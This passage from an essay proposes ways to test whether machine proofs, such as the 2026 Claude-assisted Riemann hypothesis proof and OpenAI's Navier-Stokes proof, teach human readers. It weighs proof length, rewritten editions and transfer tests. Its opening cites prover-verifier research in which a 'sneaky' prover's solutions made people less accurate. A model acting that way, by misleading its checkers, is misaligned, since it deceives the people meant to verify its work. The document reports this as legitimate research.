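The best evidence for stand-in readers comes from the two studies that included people. Kirchner and colleagues asked people with limited time to check the provers' solutions. As training progressed, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's, even though only the small verifier had influenced the training. Hase and colleagues used two experiments with people to support using a model as a stand-in. Both studies asked people to judge or predict an answer, and neither tested whether they could solve new problems afterwards.

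Other studies add little evidence. In the 2025 teaching trial by Ai, Langer and colleagues, a language model rated the explanations but did not learn from them. Schut and colleagues did use a student network, but they gave the grandmasters only concepts that the network had learned, so nobody knows whether the players would have done worse on the concepts that were filtered out.

The missing experiment would give models and people the same raw and cleaned-up solutions, followed by the same transfer problems, and compare how much each cleanup helped the models with how much it helped the people. The number of solutions matters as much as the number of readers. With 12 solutions and an observed correlation of 0.5 between model gains and human gains, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the models might be useless predictors or very good ones. With 40 solutions,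 it runs from about 0.22 to 0.70. At the earlier estimate of 64 people per group for a medium effect, 40 solutions would require 5,120 human readings, though each person could do several. The model readings would require a few dollars' worth of computation.

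## The tests applied to the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and let ψ(X) be the sum of Λ(n) over all n up to X. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so ψ(10) is about 7.8. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for all X ≥ 2, ψ(X) differs from X by at most a constant times √X (log X)². Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about the points where the zeta function equals zero.

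On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The proof covers the zeta function and also Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions that control, for example, how many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

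### The machine checks

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The statement goes through the four gaps that the Xena blog post had described a week earlier: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

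Checking the statement was unusually easy because Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces this definition, under which every zero of zeta has real part 1/2, except those of the form −2(n + 1), where n is a natural number. The "+ 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers include zero, the same detail that made the short version of Fermat's Last Theorem false.

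Few long proofs have been checked so thoroughly, but none of the checks required anyone to follow the argument. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof that passed the computer check would very probably satisfy him, but that he did not yet understand the proof and would "have to do the work."

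### What Alpöge understood

Alpöge published the code with a four-page statement and no readable proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His account of those parts came from a machine-written summary, and he warned that it "might make zero sense".

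He did know where the approach came from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in which finite number systems take the place of the whole numbers. The aim there is to limit the number N of solutions to an equation. Stepanov's method constructs a nonzero polynomial of some degree D with a zero of multiplicity at least m at every solution. A polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counted with multiplicity, so mN ≤ D and

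N ≤ D/m.

If D = 1,200, simple zeros give an upper bound of 1,200 solutions, while zeros of multiplicity 10 lower the bound to 120.

Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's description of the substitute. Ideas from a simpler setting had led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain imitates some multiplicity. For the sum of Λ(n) up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts.

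On a re-derivation test, Alpöge would presumably do well on the top level of the plan, since he supplied much of it himself. He could also state one key choice, the length of the chain, but the only reason he gives for it is "what else could it be?" That may persuade a specialist, but it wouldn't help most readers arrive at the choice themselves. This is a four-page announcement, so it would be unfair to conclude that he could say no more.

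The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several objections to the announcement from mathematicians who think an author should understand a proof before releasing it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the question in mathematics is why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all." That was a fair verdict on the raw version in its first days, but the proof could still contain an answer. Alpöge himself expected the proof to be massively simplified, probably at once.

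### Trimming and rewriting

The rh-trim project tried to shorten the code by automatically removing parts of it. It cut about 8 per cent, which would leave about 16 million lines. None of the trimmed versions compiled, which means Lean has not verified them, so they don't count as cleanups.

Trimming achieves so little partly because a machine proof uses most of its redundant material. Rubinstein's check with nanoda, one of the independent checkers, covered the 1,484,729 declarations that the five main theorems depend on, including those from Mathlib. A program that removes only unused declarations has to keep all of these, even if a much shorter proof would need very few of them.

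On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, published two rewritten versions of the whole proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths, excluding comments and blank lines. The reading times below assume ten seconds per line, which is generous for Lean.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 48,000 hours |
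| Readable edition | 300,000 | 830 hours |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 210 hours |

The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original. At 40 hours a week, one person would need about 23 years to read the original and a little over five weeks to read the compact edition. The length score is most useful here for showing that, after 25 November, someone could at least try to learn from the proof by reading all of it, which nobody could have done before.

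The rewriting unrolled definitions and replaced arguments. Unrolling a definition means replacing its name with the expression it stands for. Suppose a program defines "good" numbers as those that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and then proves 30 lemmas about good numbers. Mathlib already has general results about remainders, but an automated search may fail to connect them with the new name. If an editor writes "leaves remainder 3" everywhere instead, the general results apply directly, and the editor can delete the 30 lemmas because they are no longer needed. Definitions normally shorten a text, but a definition can make it much longer if it leads the program to prove again what is already in Mathlib.

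Replacing an argument works on a larger scale. If an editor finds a shorter route to an intermediate result, the lemmas used only in the old route become unnecessary, as do any lemmas used only to prove those. Unrolling and replacement therefore create new unused material, which trimming alone cannot do.

The file counts fit this explanation. The original averages about 99 lines per file. The compact edition has 794 files, according to Rubinstein, and averages 96 lines without comments, so nearly all of the reduction comes from having fewer files. Whole branches of the argument very likely disappeared, though the counts don't prove it, because Sernau and colleagues may have regrouped the material.

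HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*, a summary of an article from the German publisher heise, says that Claude wrote both the new code and the explanations in it, and that the revision went beyond cleaning up. As with replacing the case tree for the chessboard with the colouring argument, a strategy that a reader finds in the compact edition may have come from the rewriting rather than the search that first proved the theorem.

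A length score and a judgement of readability also rank the two editions in opposite orders. Sernau and colleagues made the longer edition for readers, and it has four times as much code as the compact one. With comments and blank lines, the longer edition runs to about 477,000 lines and the compact one to 113,000. Comments and blank lines make up about 37 per cent of the longer edition and about a third of the compact one. A program that kept the shortest valid candidate would discard the edition made for readers. The description of that edition as readable is only its makers' opinion, and does not establish whether people learn more from it.

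### Accounts in ordinary mathematics

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began explaining the proof before the shorter editions appeared. He used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide in the style of classical analytic number theory. The first version, dated 21 November, has 164 pages, and the second, which came a day later, has 265.

The draft covers only the zeta function, and its structure is close to a plan in Hamami and Morris's sense. At the top is the Riemann hypothesis, which the draft derives from two estimates about Dirichlet characters (the periodic functions from which L-functions are built) and an inequality called (M), which puts an upper limit on a certain weighted sum over powers of primes. The draft proves the two estimates from published theorems but reduces (M) to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright,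 though it identifies which inputs it takes from the Lean code.

A reader who mastered all 265 pages would therefore know the upper branches of the plan but have to trust Lean for much of the rest. This improves on the raw version, where the upper branches were hard to find among 175,187 files. The second version also works out in full the simplest case, which involves the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight. A person could study that case completely even though the general proof has gaps.

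Rubinstein later wrote a guide to the shortened proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he explains the basic argument in 15 steps and that one of the central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A simple calculation, which is not a step in the proof, shows why such a conflict says something about primes. Suppose a nonzero whole number A is divisible by pᵐ for every prime p in some list. Then A is at least as large as the product of all these powers, ignoring its sign, so

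(sum of log p over the list) ≤ (log |A|) / m.

For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 with m = 3, |A| must be at least 210³ = 9,261,000. Showing that |A| was smaller would give a contradiction. The inequality has the same form as Stepanov's, with the size of A in place of the degree and repeated divisibility in place of repeated zeros.

This is the first description of the proof that looks like a strategy, because a mathematician could try it on another problem. Like the colouring argument, it fits in a sentence. But the colouring argument leaves the reader only some counting to do, whereas here most of the difficulty lies in constructing the objects and limiting their size, so someone could remember the sentence and still make no progress.

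Root.cz mentions two much longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. According to the site, AI did a significant part of the work on both, and neither has had a complete independent review by people. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the code into an article within a few days. Slijepčević says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the team also gave the proof a much more understandable logical structure.

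Rewriting the code was safe because Lean can confirm that the compact edition still proves the theorem, but no checker confirms that these prose accounts describe the code correctly. An account written by a language model may contain a plausible step that fails or that the Lean proof doesn't take. Only a person who follows both the account and the proof can detect such a step, and that takes much longer than compiling the code.

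One of the proof's repositories reportedly included a statement that no mathematician had read the proof through. The new accounts don't contradict this, but they make it less likely to still be true. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, had noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Partial understanding is clearly more common, since somebody who can explain the tension between divisibility and size has understood something about it.

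### The extension to other number fields

On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's release, the company Axiom announced that it had extended the method to more number fields. A number field contains the rational numbers, a root of some polynomial, and every number that arithmetic can make from them. One example is the set of all numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Each number field has its own version of zeta, called a Dedekind zeta function, and its own version of the Riemann hypothesis.

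Axiom's announcement covers two infinite classes of number fields, totally real fields and CM fields. A field is totally real if all the roots of the polynomial that defines it are real. A CM field is formed by adding to a totally real field the square root of a number that is negative under every embedding of that field in the real numbers. The simplest example is the field of numbers a + bi, where a and b are rational. Inc. Russia describes a 73-page paper and about 1.33 million lines of Lean code, which assume three published theorems as axioms instead of proving them.

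According to Root.cz, an independent check on 30 November confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three outside axioms. The check did not establish that the axioms match the published theorems. If one of them is slightly too strong, everything that depends on it could be invalid, and Lean would still accept the code. The extension therefore has much weaker support than the original theorem, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

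If the result holds, it is a transfer result of a sort, but not every field in the two classes is a new problem. For the numbers a + bi, the Dedekind zeta function is simply

ζ(s) × L(s),

where L is a Dirichlet L-function. A product is zero only where one of its factors is, so Alpöge's theorem already settles this field, and the same holds for every field whose symmetries commute with one another. A fair transfer set would have to separate such cases from the rest.

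| Field generated by | Class | What a reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| √2, or i | Totally real, or CM | Only the factorisation into known functions |
| A root of x³ − 4x − 1 | Totally real | A new argument, because Dirichlet L-functions are not enough |
| A root of x³ − 2 | Neither, since one root is real and two are not | Something beyond the announced extension |

Even with the easy cases removed, the announcement doesn't show that a cleaned-up text conveyed a method. Axiom builds AI systems that produce formal mathematics, and the two news reports don't separate the work of its software from that of its mathematicians. The shorter editions had been public for four days, but Axiom could have worked from the original, from an exposition or from Alpöge's four pages, in which he wrote that he expected the method to extend further with more time. To credit the cleanup, one would need to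 know what an equally strong team could have done with the raw version alone.

The extension is also a new machine solution that needs cleanup, with over 17 times as many lines as the compact edition. Axiom evidently extended a method without producing a text that people can easily read, so successful transfer by a machine doesn't guarantee understanding by a person.

### The Navier-Stokes proof

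The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. OpenAI's AI agents found an argument that settled a forced version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI published the proof as a 166-page paper on 8 September 2026. Readers of the Riemann hypothesis proof had no conventional paper to study.

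Early readers judged that the paper taught little, but by late October specialists had reportedly grasped its ideas. If both groups read the same 166 pages, the difference came from about seven weeks of work by the readers, and an evaluator who stopped in September would have underestimated what people could learn from the proof. However, specialists may have explained the proof to one another or supplied reasons it doesn't state, so the text can't be credited with all of the improvement.

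Both verdicts are also self-reports of understanding. It would be more informative to test whether the specialists can now say, for example, which forces the construction allows, where the argument needs the force to be smooth, or what goes wrong if the force is removed. The last question is especially useful because the version without a force is harder, and a reader who has only memorised the steps may not know which of them fails.

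A further difficulty is that the Lean proof and the paper differ. Lean has accepted only the Lean proof, so that is the machine solution, whereas people have studied the paper. A specialist who can rebuild the paper's argument has understood something, but it may not be the argument Lean accepted.

The mismatch between the paper and the Lean proof affects trust as well as measurement. If the two prove the same theorem by different routes, Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true but not that the paper's proof is correct. If they state different theorems, it doesn't even show that the paper's theorem is true. The first task is therefore to compare the statements, and tools can do part of this only if somebody has written the paper's theorem in Lean.

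An evaluator could compare the routes by writing a plan for each text and marking the choices on which the plans differ. Those choices can then be used to identify which solution a reader has learned. Suppose the plans share eleven key choices and differ on four. A reader who makes the paper's choice on all four has learned the paper's solution, and the evaluator shouldn't count those four as evidence that the reader understands the Lean proof. The mismatch hardly matters for understanding if the main idea is among the eleven shared choices, but if it is among the four, the reader has understood a different solution from the one in the Lean proof.

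Rubinstein's 265-page draft describes the original development of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Three days later, Sernau and colleagues replaced some of its arguments in a compact edition. Someone who has studied the draft could fail to recognise parts of the compact edition, although both prove the same theorem. Several expositions and three Lean versions are now in circulation, so a claim that someone understands the proof needs to specify which version.

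The Navier-Stokes result also has a possible extension. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. According to Hindustan Times, the two had posted their own papers on the breakdown of fluid equations under a smooth force on the day OpenAI announced its result. They already had a method, so it would be a mistake to treat their stronger solution as transfer from OpenAI's paper. Comparing them with people who had only seen the problem would greatly exaggerate the benefit of reading the paper.

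### Which tests exist for these proofs

For the Riemann hypothesis, length is the only test with a clear before-and-after result. The cleanup shortened the proof by a factor of about 230. Deductive compression, which ranks a raw version above its cleanup, fell by the same factor because the theorem statements are identical in both versions.

The checking times for the two versions can't be compared. Sutherland's run of nanoda on the original took about 28 minutes with 80 threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes with 64. Rubinstein's check of the compact edition took five hours because it ran six checkers, some of them much slower. A comparison would require running the same checker on both versions on the same machine. The result would interest people who maintain proof libraries more than people who want to learn the argument.

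Nobody has published a proper compression score, but Sutherland's files are enough to calculate a crude one. The exported form of the original proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and an ordinary compression program, which mostly finds repeated strings of text, reduces it to 7.7, a factor of eight. The rewriting cut the number of lines of source code by a factor of about 230. The two ratios measure different files, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the excess was mathematics the theorem didn't need rather than repeated text. A library-learning program that extracts repeated passages would probably have left most of the excess in place.

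Axiom's extension now makes it possible to measure lemma reuse. An evaluator could search its 1.33 million lines for statements that also appear in the original or compact proof. The evaluator could then give one copy of a prover the compact edition's lemmas and another copy only Mathlib, and have both try to prove the theorem about totally real fields. Without that control, the overlap would show only that Axiom started from the same code. Like any reuse count, the result would be better evidence about the compact edition's statements than about its explanations.

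No one has run a re-derivation test on either proof. The expositions come closest, but their writers had the source in front of them and used AI models throughout, so they resemble Grabowski's formal version of the Robbins proof more than a reconstruction from memory. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably too long to rebuild in any reasonable session. Two smaller tasks look feasible:

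- Derive the hypothesis from (M) and the two estimates, a week after studying Rubinstein's draft.
- Rebuild the lemniscate case, which the draft works out completely.

The comparison group for these tasks should see more than the theorem. Stepanov's method is half a century old, and Alpöge's statement reveals the chain of lifts, so people who know both already have part of the plan. To measure what the longer text adds, the evaluator has to give everyone that information, as with Winker's lemmas for the Robbins problem.

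The lemniscate case could also lead to a transfer test that people could finish. The lemniscate corresponds to the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x, which has an unusual symmetry involving i. The curve y² = x³ + 1 has a similar symmetry involving a cube root of 1. Readers who had studied the first case could try to set up the second, and a curve with no such symmetry could test whether they know where the method stops working. Specialists would have to confirm that the construction works well enough for the test to be fair.

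As usual, few readers are qualified to take part in a teaching experiment, but Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses allow the design that would have suited the grandmasters. Each reader could try to explain or prove all thirteen hypotheses, study six chosen at random in the readable edition, and then try all thirteen again. There are 1,716 ways to choose six hypotheses from thirteen, so if studying had no effect, the six studied would show the six largest improvements with a probability of 1 in 1,716. The hypotheses probably depend on one another, so studying some may help readers with the others, which would make the measured effect too small.

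Terence Tao has pointed out, as The Algorithmic Bridge reports, that the proof at least has a human author whom people can consult. That will speed up understanding, but it complicates this kind of experiment, because readers who have talked to Alpöge, or heard a lecture by someone who has, have had help beyond the text. The number of specialists who know the proof only from the text falls every week.

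Of the remaining options for both proofs, using models as stand-in readers would take the fewest resources. At ten tokens per line, the original would be about 170 million tokens, so an evaluator would have to give a model matching excerpts instead of whole versions. Each excerpt could be a proof of the same intermediate result, taken from the original, the compact edition, or the readable edition with or without comments. The model would then try to prove related results that the excerpt doesn't mention. Because Claude wrote the editions, the reader should be a different company's model, in case the explanations are easier for Claude to use, and its training should have ended before 20 November.

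None of these tests can yet measure how much a good human explanation would have helped, because neither proof has one to compare with. This could change for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page manuscript with a separate potential proof, without using AI. According to thezvi, Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, an evaluator could measure what fraction of its benefit the compact and readable editions deliver. The human proof won't necessarily help readers more just because a person wrote it, and at 940 pages it will need some cleanup too.
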